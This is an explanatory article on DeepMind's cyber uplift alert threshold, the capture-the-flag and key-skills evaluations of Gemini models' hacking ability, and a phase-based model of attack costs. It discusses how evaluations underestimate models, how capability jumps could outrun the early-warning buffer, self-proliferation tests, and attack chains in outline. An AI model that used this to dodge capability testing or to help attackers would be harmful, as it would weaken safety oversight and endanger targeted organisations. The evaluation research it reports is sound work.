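# Gemini's offensive cyber capabilities and the Cyber Uplift alert threshold

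## What is the cyber uplift alert threshold?

The cyber uplift alert threshold is a warning mark that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, uses when it tests how well its Gemini models can help with cyberattacks. Gemini is a family of large AI models that write text and computer code and can operate software tools. When a model passes the threshold, DeepMind takes it as a sign that Gemini models may soon become capable enough to help attackers do severe harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the threshold in 2025, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

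The alert threshold is part of the Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind's published rules for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable models. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the framework in May 2024 and wrote that these risks were beyond the capabilities of models at the time. The framework has since been revised three times. The first revision, version 2.0, came out in February 2025 as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and the Gemini 2.5 result was based on its definitions. Other developers have similar rules. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry body has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

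### The two critical levels for cyber

DeepMind sets the alert threshold in relation to a critical capability level, the level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. To find this level, DeepMind studies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and identifies the smallest set of abilities it would need. Because the level describes a model without safeguards, a company may still release a model that has reached it if refusals, monitoring and protection of the model's files reduce the risk enough. DeepMind calls its levels conservative but acknowledges that it is unclear how closely they correspond to real-world harm.

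Version 2.0 had two such levels for cyberattacks. Cyber Uplift Level 1 concerns uplift, meaning the extra success or cost savings an attacker gains from using the model. A model reaches this level if it can "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and thereby cut their overall cost, in money or other resources, by a factor of ten or more. According to the footnotes, high-impact attacks include stealing or deleting sensitive information from organisations with strong security, disrupting those organisations' key systems, and causing large and predictable effects on critical national infrastructure. The footnotes also say that the reduction is measured against what attackers could do with the AI technology and tools of 2024, so help that older models already gave does not count.

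The word "overall" makes the threshold hard to reach. Suppose an attack costs a criminal group $1 million with 2024 tools, and half of that goes on writing malicious software. A model that wrote all the software for free would halve the cost to $500,000. To cut the cost tenfold, it would have to save the group $900,000, which means helping with nearly everything the group spends money on. In general, if phase *i* of an attack takes a share *s*ᵢ of the cost and the model makes that phase *r*ᵢ times cheaper, the whole attack becomes 1/Σ(*s*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ) times cheaper, and the phases where the model helps least dominate the sum.

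DeepMind chose cost as its measure because AI could automate and speed up attacks, making them cheaper (Google DeepMind, 2025). Cyber Uplift Level 1 concerns fairly well-resourced attackers who can already attack a government body or a power grid without AI. The worry is that they would do so much more often if each attempt cost a tenth as much. Google DeepMind adds that cyber defence may also improve, which would reduce the effect.

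Cyber Autonomy Level 1 covered a different danger. A model would reach it by drastically reducing the cost of end-to-end attacks, for example by automating them fully, on organisations with limited security. Individuals with little expertise can already carry out attacks on such targets, so the model would add scale more than sophistication: one person could run many attacks at once. The two levels can come apart in either direction. A model might break into badly protected small businesses from start to finish by itself and be of little use against a well-defended bank. Another might be unable to finish any attack alone and still save a skilled team most of its working hours. (Later versions of the framework keep only an uplift level for cyber, with a new definition that no longer mentions the factor of ten.)

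### How a hacking exercise becomes a score

Nobody can directly observe how much money an unreleased model would save a criminal group, so DeepMind uses what it calls early warning evaluations, which test how close a model is to a critical capability level. For cyber, these are mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag".

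In an invented example of a capture-the-flag challenge, a simulated server hosts a bicycle shop's website, and a file that only the shop's administrator can open contains the string BLUE-HERON-42. The model receives the server's address and an instruction to find the string. It might list the services running on the machine, notice a backup that the shop left open to visitors, find the administrator's password in it, log in, and open the file. The model captures the flag if it returns BLUE-HERON-42, and gets no credit without the string, even if it describes the shop's weaknesses well.

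A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a harness, which is software that runs the model's commands on a computer and feeds back the results. Google used a simple harness for Gemini 2.5 that prompted the model to think about its plan and adjust it, and let it run Python scripts and commands in Bash, a standard command-line language. The resulting score depends on both the model and the harness, so a better harness can raise it without any change to the model. For that reason, the framework commits DeepMind to testing models with suitable harnesses, so that the results also cover the systems other people are likely to build.

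Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of N attempts captured the flag, so "solved" means that the model can do it sometimes. The main text of Google's report puts N between 10 and 50, depending on the set of challenges, while a chart caption puts the lower end at 5 for the older sets. Suppose the bicycle-shop challenge takes five steps and a model gets each of them right 60% of the time. A single attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%, but the chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.6⁵)³⁰, or about 91%. The higher figure is the better guide for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and the lower one for an attacker whose first failure sets off an alarm. One success in N is a reasonable rule for an early warning because it errs towards warning too soon.

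Google reasoned that a model that does badly on capture-the-flag challenges cannot fully automate attacks, which rules out Cyber Autonomy Level 1. Uplift is harder to rule out, because the model might still speed up people in phases of an attack that the challenges leave out. Google therefore added a second set of 48 challenges, the key skills benchmark, which covers more of what attackers do. It used this benchmark as a proxy for uplift because even partial automation of these skills could reduce the resources an attack needs. That is plausible, but the benchmark does not directly measure the reduction.

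### The alert threshold and its safety buffer

The alert threshold is a mark on these evaluations, set below the critical capability level. It is meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before DeepMind runs the tests again, not that the model has already reached it. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 but had not reached the level itself. Google thought revised models might reach it "in the next few months". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also describes an intermediate verdict. When the evidence does not let DeepMind exclude that a model has reached a critical level, it records that it "cannot rule out" the possibility and applies mitigations accordingly.

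DeepMind calls the distance between the two marks the safety buffer. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set the size of this buffer. DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines computing power, data, model size and better algorithms into one number, and fine-tuning is the further training that follows a model's main training run. DeepMind would design the evaluations so that a model was sure to pass them before it came within one testing interval of the critical level.

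Suppose models reach the critical level at an effective compute of K. If a model with effective compute E has not passed the evaluation, it must still be more than a factor of six away, so 6E is less than K. The next test is due at 6E, so it will take place before any model reaches K, and DeepMind will have time to prepare. Google put the same idea more loosely in 2025, saying that if a model stays below the alert threshold, models are unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular test.

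Version 2.0 of the framework no longer gives numbers and refers only to regular evaluation. The Gemini 2.5 report places the alert thresholds "significantly below" the critical levels, while the 2026 version of the framework places them only "marginally earlier". Google published Gemini 2.5's cyber scores but not the score that marks the alert threshold, so outsiders cannot work out how far the threshold was below the critical level.

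### What the buffer assumes

The alert threshold works only if a model's abilities don't jump past the buffer between two tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), a DeepMind paper, calls this assumption approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. A jump does little damage if it doesn't take a model from complete inability to reliable success, if such jumps are rare enough to handle one by one, and if it is confined to a narrow skill, because the other skills that a real attack needs would still limit the attacker. The arithmetic of Cyber Uplift Level 1 supports the last condition, since a sudden gain in one phase of an attack cannot make the whole attack ten times cheaper unless the other phases cost almost nothing.

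There is decent evidence for continuity in broad measures of ability. Shah and colleagues cite forecasts of aggregate benchmark scores that were off by at most 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute. They found only a few cases of a model going from chance level to above 90% on a task in one step, and the two they describe involved roughly ten times as much training compute or more. But they also report that scores on individual tasks are often unpredictable even when the aggregate is smooth, and a few dozen hacking challenges are much closer to individual tasks than to a broad benchmark.

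All-or-nothing scoring adds to the difficulty because the score can jump much more than the underlying skill. If the model in the bicycle-shop example improves from 30% to 60% reliability on each step, its chance of solving the challenge within 30 attempts rises from about 7% to about 91%. Shah and colleagues mention research that attributes most reported leaps in AI ability to metrics of this kind, but they do not find that wholly reassuring, since people often care about whether the task gets finished. Allowing many attempts makes the leap happen earlier in the model's development, which helps a warning system, but the leap still occurs.

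The assumption of continuous progress could fail in several ways. A new scientific paradigm might bring an entirely different rate of progress. A radically new training technique could do something similar on a smaller scale, which the paper considers unlikely but possible. Reasoning might also become coherent enough to unlock many abilities at once. Even if the assumption holds, it covers only progress per unit of compute, research effort and data, and the paper expressly makes no such claim about progress per month. If AI systems took over much of AI research, far more progress could occur between two tests on a fixed schedule. The framework allows DeepMind to test more often or move the threshold if the buffer starts to look too thin, but this helps only if someone notices in time.

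A better harness is the best-documented way around the buffer. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from cybersecurity in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new harness from a project called Naptime and no further training, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several. This result concerned one narrow class of flaw, but a good harness may well improve many skills at once. Shah and colleagues also note the danger that if outsiders find such a technique for a model already on the market, its users gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

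Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, go further and reject the assumptions behind the buffer as unjustifiable. They argue that the gap between the early abilities and the dangerous ones might be smaller than expected, so that the dangerous ones arrive before the next test, or that there might be no gap because one improvement produces both. They also argue that tests can only establish a lower bound on what a model can do, since failing to capture a flag does little to show that the model lacks the ability.

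Barnett and Thiergart's argument mainly weakens the reassurance DeepMind takes from a model staying below the threshold. It casts much less doubt on an alert that has been triggered, since an alert is based on what the model actually did. They also accept that, for misuse by people, thorough tests of a finished model could catch a sudden ability before release, even if no earlier test gave warning. The testers would have to be better than attackers at finding out what the model can do, and the developer would have to keep the model from being stolen in the meantime. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet the first condition.

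## How well could Gemini models hack in 2024?

Google DeepMind tested Gemini for dangerous abilities before it had published any threshold for judging the scores. Google's first technical report on Gemini, *Gemini* (2023), describes the tests as an early warning system and only outlines the hacking results. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model, could solve various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published a detailed paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in March 2024. Google later used their hacking challenges to test Gemini 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5.

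By the summer of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro could solve most student-level challenges but no professional-level ones. Google has since replaced all of these models, so the scores don't measure what a current Gemini model can do. These results are why Google needed different tests by 2025.

### The challenges

Phuong and colleagues used three sets of capture-the-flag challenges. The easiest, InterCode-CTF, comes from *InterCode* (2023), an academic benchmark, and consists of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a hacking competition for students. In each task, the model gets an instruction and some files, and has to find a hidden flag. It works inside a virtual container, a sealed-off simulated computer, because some of the actions required could do irreversible damage on a real one. Typical tasks involve breaking a code, recovering evidence from files, or working out what a program does without its source code.

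The 13 medium challenges are DeepMind's own. In each, the model controls one machine and attacks another. The tasks include exploiting a flaw in a website, finding a ready-made program that exploits a known flaw, gaining administrator powers from an ordinary Linux account, and password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. The 13 hard challenges came from Hack The Box, a commercial platform where security professionals practise.

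Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) puts the three sets at the level of a college student, a graduate student and an experienced professional. The college label may overstate the difficulty of the first set, InterCode-CTF. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), a study that tested its own AI agents on that set, describes it as high-school level.

The models had ten attempts at each challenge and needed only one success, according to Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, the guide to a public version of the in-house set. (The UK government's AI Security Institute hosts Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests.) In one in-house challenge, db_3, the model has to find the administrator's password in an application's database. The prompt points it to a short list of likely passwords, as do the prompts of three other challenges that involve guessing or cracking passwords.

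Trying every password on a supplied list is a short, well-defined task, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra could do some tasks of that kind. Without the hint, the model would have to choose which login to attack, find a suitable password list, and recognize when an approach wasn't working. That is much closer to the exploration and planning that every Gemini 1.0 model failed at.

A badly worded prompt can also make a model fail a challenge. Until May 2026, the public version of db_3 asked for the administrator's "password hash", a scrambled form of the password, when the correct answer was the password itself. A model that followed the instruction literally would have looked for something that wasn't there. The set has 13 challenges, so each is worth almost 8% of the score.

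### The scores

*Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on smaller models that anyone can download, gives the clearest comparison because it lists Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 alongside them. Google's written summaries do not include the counts for Gemini 2.0, so the table gives Google's description of the trend instead.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (easy) | In-house (medium) | Hack The Box (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
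| CodeGemma 1 7B | 12/76 | 0/13 | 0/13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34/76 | 1/13 | 0/13 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28/76 | 3/13 | 0/13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62/76 | 4/13 | 0/13 |
| Gemini 2.0 models | little below Gemini 2.5 | significant improvement, little below Gemini 2.5 | no further progress |

The score on the easy set rose from 37% with Gemini 1.0 Ultra to 82% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the in-house set, the two models differed by one challenge, which could easily be luck. Scores on that set improved later, with Gemini 2.0.

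Bigger models generally did better. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), a thesis on AI in cyber operations, notes that Phuong and colleagues tested three tiers of Gemini 1.0 on InterCode-CTF challenges. Google's first report credits only Ultra, and the Gemini Advanced product that ran on it, with solving entry-level challenges. But size did not fully determine performance. Gemma 2 27B, which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved six more of the easy student challenges than Gemini 1.0 Ultra but two fewer of the harder in-house ones. A good score on the easy challenges was therefore a poor predictor of performance on the harder set.

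The models may have made some progress on the Hack The Box challenges despite scoring zero, because capture-the-flag challenges give no credit for partial solutions. *Gemma 2* also reports results from tests that do give partial credit. They measure self-proliferation, the ability of an AI agent to copy itself to other machines and obtain the resources to keep running. Gemini 1.0 Ultra completed 16 of the 45 intermediate steps and Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 25, but neither finished any of the ten tasks, even the easiest, installing a Bitcoin wallet.

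### Spotting flaws in code

Phuong and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise security flaws by reading code. The original suite included three such tests, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices. In DiverseVul, the model judges whether code contains a vulnerability. In SPI and SecretPatch, it judges whether a change to a program fixes a security problem. Both skills are useful to attackers. Someone who recognises a security fix knows which flaw to attack on computers that have not installed it.

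Google's first Gemini report calls the accuracy on both kinds of task "notably low". According to the figures in *Gemma 2*, Gemini 1.0 Ultra was right 54% of the time on DiverseVul, 59% on SPI and 74% on SecretPatch. Google describes results like the first two as close to chance. The SecretPatch score is higher, but raw accuracy can overstate a model's skill when most questions in a set have the same right answer.

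Gemini 1.5 Pro was not much better than its predecessor at detecting vulnerabilities, although it solved more than twice as many InterCode-CTF challenges. It scored 58% on DiverseVul but did worse than its predecessor on SPI (56%) and SecretPatch (67%). It scored 60% on PrimeVul, a newer test, but only 51% on a variant that pairs each flawed function with its repaired version. The drop suggests that the model was responding more to the general look of risky code than to the flaw itself.

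So the progress on hacking exercises in 2024 did not come with a general grasp of software security. But this conclusion rests on multiple-choice questions about short pieces of code, while a person looking for a vulnerability can run the program, read the surrounding code and try things out. Poor scores on such questions are decent evidence that Gemini could not spot flaws at a glance, but much weaker evidence about what it could find with tools and time.

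### How comparable are the scores?

The table partly reflects Gemini getting better at hacking and partly reflects Google's changes to the tests and the software around the models.

The original InterCode-CTF has 100 tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 report used 81, and Google later removed five more because they required internet access, which it does not allow in these tests for security reasons, leaving the 76 in the table. Inspect Evals' *InterCode* keeps 78 of the original 100 and gives the same reason for dropping the other 22. *Gemma 2* warns that its results are not comparable with those other groups report.

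Changes in the task set don't explain all the differences between published scores. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* quotes a success rate of 29% from Phuong and colleagues, while the table has 37% for the best Gemini 1.0 model. Even if Gemini 1.0 Ultra had failed all five tasks that Google removed, its 28 successes out of 81 would have been a rate of 35%, still well above 29%. Something else must have differed, such as the harness or the way of counting.

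In a footnote to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google says that the performance of Gemini 1.5 Pro had "increased significantly" since the Gemini 1.5 report. Google thinks the likely causes were further training after the main training run and improvements to its test harness. Part of the rise in scores from Gemini 1.0 to 1.5 may therefore reflect a better test harness, but the published figures do not show how much.

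The number of attempts also differed. Phuong and colleagues used 10 per challenge, while Google used 5 to 30 for its 2025 chart of the same suite, depending on how complex the challenge was. If a model solves a challenge on 5% of its attempts, the chance that the challenge counts as solved is about 23% with 5 attempts, 40% with 10 and 79% with 30.

Differences in harness that are easy to overlook can lower a model's score. In April 2026, Inspect Evals replaced the standard agent for the in-house challenges, partly because the old one could get stuck when a content filter stopped the model's output. It would repeat the same step until it ran out of messages, and the run would look like a failure to hack even if the model could have solved the challenge. It is unknown whether anything like this affected Google's own runs.

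### Did the tests underestimate the models?

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* argues that earlier studies had not reached the full extent of the models' capabilities. Its agents solved 95% of InterCode-CTF by December 2024 with what it describes as straightforward prompting and agent design. The paper calls for stronger evaluations of risky abilities.

The comparison does not quite prove this, because better models and better harnesses both contributed, and we can't separate their effects from the two headline numbers alone. Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 in early 2024, while the agents that reached 95% came at the end of a year in which AI models improved quickly. Google's footnote about Gemini 1.5 Pro is stronger evidence, because it concerns a single model whose score rose after its release. The first published scores on the easy set do seem to have been too low, perhaps by a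 lot.

There is much less reason to think that poor test software held the models back on the Hack The Box challenges. Google improved its test software and went through several generations of models, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro still solved only one of the 13. If the software had been the main obstacle, one would expect the models to have solved a few more. The simpler explanation is that the models were not good enough, though better test software from outside Google might have helped them solve more.

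Gemini 1.5 Pro failed all 13 professional-level challenges, so it is unlikely that it could solve a large share of such challenges, but it might still solve an occasional one. A model that could solve one in five would still fail all of a random 13 about 5% of the time.

Scores can also be too high, because people often publish solutions to old hacking competitions and a model may have read some of them in training. The public in-house set's maintainers keep the real flags out of code that web crawlers can reach, but anyone can still post a description of how to solve a challenge. Older public sets such as InterCode-CTF are more exposed to this problem, which is another reason to be cautious about high scores on them.

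### Why the suite stopped being useful

By 2025, this suite had very few challenges that one Gemini model could solve and another could not. Google wrote that InterCode-CTF and the in-house challenges had become too easy and that Hack The Box was still too difficult, so all three gave little information about how Gemini 2.5 compared with earlier generations.

The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 easy challenges, 10 in-house challenges and one from Hack The Box. The later version solved 74 easy challenges, 11 in-house challenges and one from Hack The Box. It was impossible to tell from these scores whether the model had become better or worse at hacking, because the Hack The Box challenges were so much harder than the in-house ones that a model could improve a great deal without its score changing.

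This made the suite a poor early warning. Scores on two of the sets were already near the maximum, so the next clear sign of progress could only come from Hack The Box. By then, a model would already be solving challenges at the level of an experienced professional.

Google still used the suite to rule out full automation. The argument was stronger in 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro failed all of the Hack The Box challenges and nine of the 13 in-house ones. It weakened as Gemini models solved more of the in-house challenges, because it then rested almost entirely on Hack The Box. Cyber Autonomy Level 1 concerned attacks on organisations with limited security, and some of those may be easier to break into than a machine designed to challenge professionals. Google argued that the hard challenges are the ones that represent the difficulty of real-world scenarios. That is more convincing for a target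 with competent security than for a small business that never updates its software.

The suite provided much less evidence about how much Gemini 1.0 could help a human attacker. The model's main weakness was planning over many steps, which a skilled person working with it would do instead. That person could choose the target, split the attack into short tasks and give the model only the ones it does well.

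The in-house challenges also left gaps. They cover getting into machines and gaining control of them, but not researching a target organisation, writing new malicious software or staying hidden after a break-in, all of which can take up much of an attacker's time. The suite also lacked a comparison with people. The Future of Life Institute credits Google with a high level of detail on its cyber tests, but lists comparisons only with other AI models. It does list human comparisons for some of Google's tests in other areas. Counting captured flags does not measure uplift directly, which would require comparing how long attackers take with and without the model.

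## How does DeepMind break a cyberattack into parts it can test?

DeepMind's first hacking tests left out much of an attacker's work, including research on the target and staying hidden after a break-in. In March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at DeepMind published *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, which describes a method for choosing tests that cover more of this work. They start from records of real attacks, look for the parts that require the most resources from attackers, and test whether a model can do those parts. The key skills benchmark, which DeepMind uses to judge uplift, came out of this research.

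The method is based on the time, skill and money that an attack takes. Finding a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and haven't fixed, can take expert analysts months. Steps this hard have limited the most advanced attacks to skilled, well-funded groups. If a model could do the same work in an afternoon, many more groups could carry out these attacks. Speeding up a step that was already easy makes little difference, even if the model scores well on a test of that step.

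### The phases of an attack

Rodriguez and colleagues borrow a model from Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, that divides a cyberattack into seven phases. In an invented example, criminals want to extort money from an accountancy firm:

1. Reconnaissance: they find out who works at the firm and what software it uses.
2. Weaponisation: they write a malicious program and hide it in a fake invoice.
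3. Delivery: they email the invoice to a payroll clerk.
4. Exploitation: the clerk opens it, and a flaw in the firm's document software lets the program run.
5. Installation: the program changes the computer's settings so that it starts again after every reboot.
6. Command and control: the program contacts a server that the criminals run and waits for instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the criminals copy the client files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

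The researchers also use MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. It is more detailed than the seven phases. For example, under the goal of getting into a network, it lists techniques such as sending a malicious attachment to a chosen employee. Both frameworks are standard among security professionals. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that AI companies set out the steps of an attack in this way and state their assumptions clearly.

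Rodriguez and colleagues compared existing AI tests with the phases and found that much of the testing focused on exploitation. Testers had paid little attention to evasion (avoiding detection) or persistence (keeping access to a machine once inside). The researchers think AI could help attackers considerably with both.

### Seven kinds of attack

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, had catalogued more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. Rodriguez and colleagues combined these records with a large set of data on other cyber incidents and picked out attack patterns that were both likely and potentially very harmful. They ended up with seven:

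| Attack chain | What the attacker does | Past example | Work that AI might take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks people into opening a malicious file or link | Democratic National Committee email leak (2016) | Researching targets and writing convincing messages |
| Malware | Plants malicious software on the target's computers | WannaCry (2017) | Writing new variants that security software doesn't recognise |
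| Denial of service | Floods a service with traffic until it stops working | Dyn (2016) | Directing hijacked computers and adapting to filters |
| Man-in-the-middle | Secretly intercepts traffic between two parties | GuptiMiner (2024) | Analysing and altering the traffic as it passes |
| SQL injection | Slips database commands into a website's input fields | TalkTalk (2015) | Finding vulnerable fields and getting past web firewalls |
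| Zero-day attack | Uses a vulnerability that nobody has fixed | Stuxnet (2010) | Finding the vulnerability and writing code to exploit it |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit | Roundcube Webmail (2024) | Finding weak pages and disguising the code |

DeepMind compares this collection to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Statisticians track the price of the same basket from year to year, and DeepMind wants to track what the same attacks would cost with each new model. It plans to update the basket as attackers change their methods.

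The seven categories overlap. Stuxnet, the example of a zero-day attack, was also malware, and phishing is a common way to deliver malware. The overlap matters little for finding skills to test, since a skill that several kinds of attack require is a good candidate. It would matter more if DeepMind wanted to calculate the average saving across all attacks, because that depends on how much weight each kind of attack gets.

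### Finding the bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a phase that attackers find hard to get past. To identify possible bottlenecks, the researchers studied detailed reconstructions of attacks that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, had made. They considered how much time, labour and expertise each phase took, and how hard it was to repeat on a larger scale. In a zero-day attack, for instance, the attacker must find the vulnerability, write an exploit that works reliably on different systems, and use it before the maintainers learn of the problem and fix it.

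To check these judgements, they asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the work and money needed to repeat 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the NotPetya malware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Each expert received a detailed description of what the attackers had done in every phase of two attacks. For each phase, the expert estimated how many days of work a typical Google security specialist would need to repeat it without AI, and how much money they would spend on things such as hardware.

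Seven of the attacks had two experts, who saw each other's reasoning and could revise the estimates. Six had only one expert making estimates, and a second commented anonymously. The researchers converted the days of work into money using a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
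|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

Weaponisation and reconnaissance together accounted for more than half of an attack's cost on average. Both involve a lot of research and programming, which language models are relatively good at. But the 13 attacks had 34 bottlenecks, an average of between two and three each, so help with a single phase would usually leave at least one other bottleneck. In large data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases than in other attacks.

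One attack can change these averages a great deal. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and its average share of the cost falls from 17.6% to 11%. If both shares are averages over all the attacks, as the table suggests, actions on objectives must have accounted for about 97% of the estimated cost of SolarWinds. A model that helped only with weaponisation would have saved the SolarWinds attackers almost nothing, even though weaponisation is the largest cost on average.

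### The key skills benchmark

To test the bottlenecks, the researchers took 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that makes security tests for AI models. The challenges were not public, so their solutions were unlikely to be in a model's training data.

In some challenges, the model must find and exploit a vulnerability in a single service or machine. In others, it must carry out an operation without setting off security software. In the most elaborate ones, it must explore a simulated network, write code and adapt to the defences as it moves through. A typical task is writing an exploit for a known vulnerability.

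Google DeepMind groups the work of a cyberattack into four key skills. Reconnaissance is finding information and applying it to an attack. Tool development is writing specialised security software, and tool usage is using existing tools for routine tasks. Operational security is staying hidden during and after an operation. DeepMind has since added v2 of its benchmark, with challenges that simulate whole attacks.

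Google's report on Gemini 2.5 counts 48 challenges, while Rodriguez and colleagues and the later Gemini 3 Pro report count 50. Google does not explain the difference, but it is probably because the set of 50 includes two "strawman" challenges, which only check that the model can follow basic instructions. The other 48 are eight easy, 28 medium and 12 hard challenges, and the Gemini 2.5 report mentions only those three difficulty levels. The discrepancy has little effect on the results, because all three documents count the same 12 hard challenges.

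Google's accounts also differ on where the challenges came from. Rodriguez and colleagues say they selected them from an existing library, while the Gemini 3 Pro report says DeepMind developed them with a third party. If the team mainly selected from Pattern Labs' existing challenges, the benchmark may have few challenges for some bottlenecks because few suitable ones existed.

### How Gemini 2.0 did

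Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from Google's faster and cheaper line. Each attempt gave it 30 turns, with one command per turn. They used two harnesses, one of their own and one from Pattern Labs.

The paper gives two different sets of results, one in the introduction and one in the section on the evaluation:

| Difficulty | What the challenges require | Solved (introduction) | Solved (evaluation section) |
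|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following basic instructions | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common vulnerability in a new setting | 6/8 | 4/8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining vulnerabilities | 4/28 | 4/28 |
| Hard | Combining different insights and writing complex code | 0/12 | 1/12 |
| Total | | 12/50 | 11/50 |

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, though the two harnesses might account for it. Either way, the model solved at least half of the easy challenges and almost none of the hard ones. The introduction also reports 1,270 attempts, or roughly 25 per challenge, of which 209 (about 16%) succeeded.

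The success rate also varied by skill. It was 40% for operational security, 30% for malware development, 11.11% for reconnaissance and 6.25% for vulnerability exploitation. These percentages match 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges, which add up to 11 of 50. If the researchers calculated them this way, there were too few challenges to conclude much about individual skills, since solving one more would have doubled the reconnaissance score.

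When the model scored low on vulnerability exploitation, it was often because it used generic strategies. If a standard approach failed, it kept trying small variations instead of looking for a different one. This especially hurt its performance on the harder challenges, which require some creativity.

The other common problem was syntax. The model used the wrong options in commands or invented options that don't exist, and such errors add up over a long task. Suppose it gets each command right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It would complete a ten-command task about 60% of the time, but a 30-command task only about 21% of the time. In practice, the harness shows the model the error messages, so it can sometimes correct itself, but each correction uses one of its 30 turns.

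Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better on operational security because those challenges depend less on long sequences of perfect commands. The challenges may also have been easier on average. The result is therefore weak evidence that Gemini 2.0 was especially good at evasion, but it does support the researchers' view that testers should examine evasion more closely.

They concluded that the model could neither carry out whole attacks by itself nor significantly assist with high-impact ones. From the tests and the records of real attempts, they judged that AI was letting attackers work faster and on a larger scale without giving them fundamentally new abilities. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) were slightly more cautious in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, writing that current models "in isolation" were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough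 capabilities.

The verdict on high-impact attacks seems well supported for this model, but it is less informative about what Google's strongest models could do, since Flash was not the most capable line in the family. Thirty commands is also very little compared with a real operation, which can last for weeks.

### From phases to the cost of a whole attack

To estimate from test results how much AI could save an attacker, DeepMind needs to know how much each phase costs and how much of it AI could take over.

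Google DeepMind described a cost model of this kind in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. Its researchers studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, data theft, state espionage, attacks on critical infrastructure, and worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves). They split each attack into the same seven phases and went through it with one or two experts, who estimated the cost of every phase. The method closely resembles the earlier survey's, but DeepMind's researchers also estimated what proportion of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

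Both sets of estimates can be put into the earlier formula for the cost of a whole attack. AI then saves a fraction Σ*s*ᵢ*a*ᵢ of that cost, where *a*ᵢ is the fraction of a phase's cost that AI removes. This sum has to reach 90% for the tenfold reduction in the original Cyber Uplift Level 1.

In an invented example, an attack costs $1 million, and its four phases make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of that cost. If AI removes 90% of the cost of the largest phase, it saves $360,000, and the attack still costs $640,000. Doing the same for the 30% phase lowers the total to $370,000, and for the 20% phase, to $190,000. The attack is now about five times cheaper, but more than half of the remaining cost comes from the smallest phase, which AI hasn't made any cheaper. The attack becomes ten times cheaper only when AI removes 90% of that phase's cost too.

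AI can't make an attack ten times cheaper if the phases it doesn't help with make up more than 10% of the original cost. At exactly 10%, every other phase would have to be free. Rodriguez and colleagues also used 10% to define a bottleneck, so leaving even one bottleneck above 10% untouched rules out a tenfold saving. They don't say whether they chose the figure for this reason.

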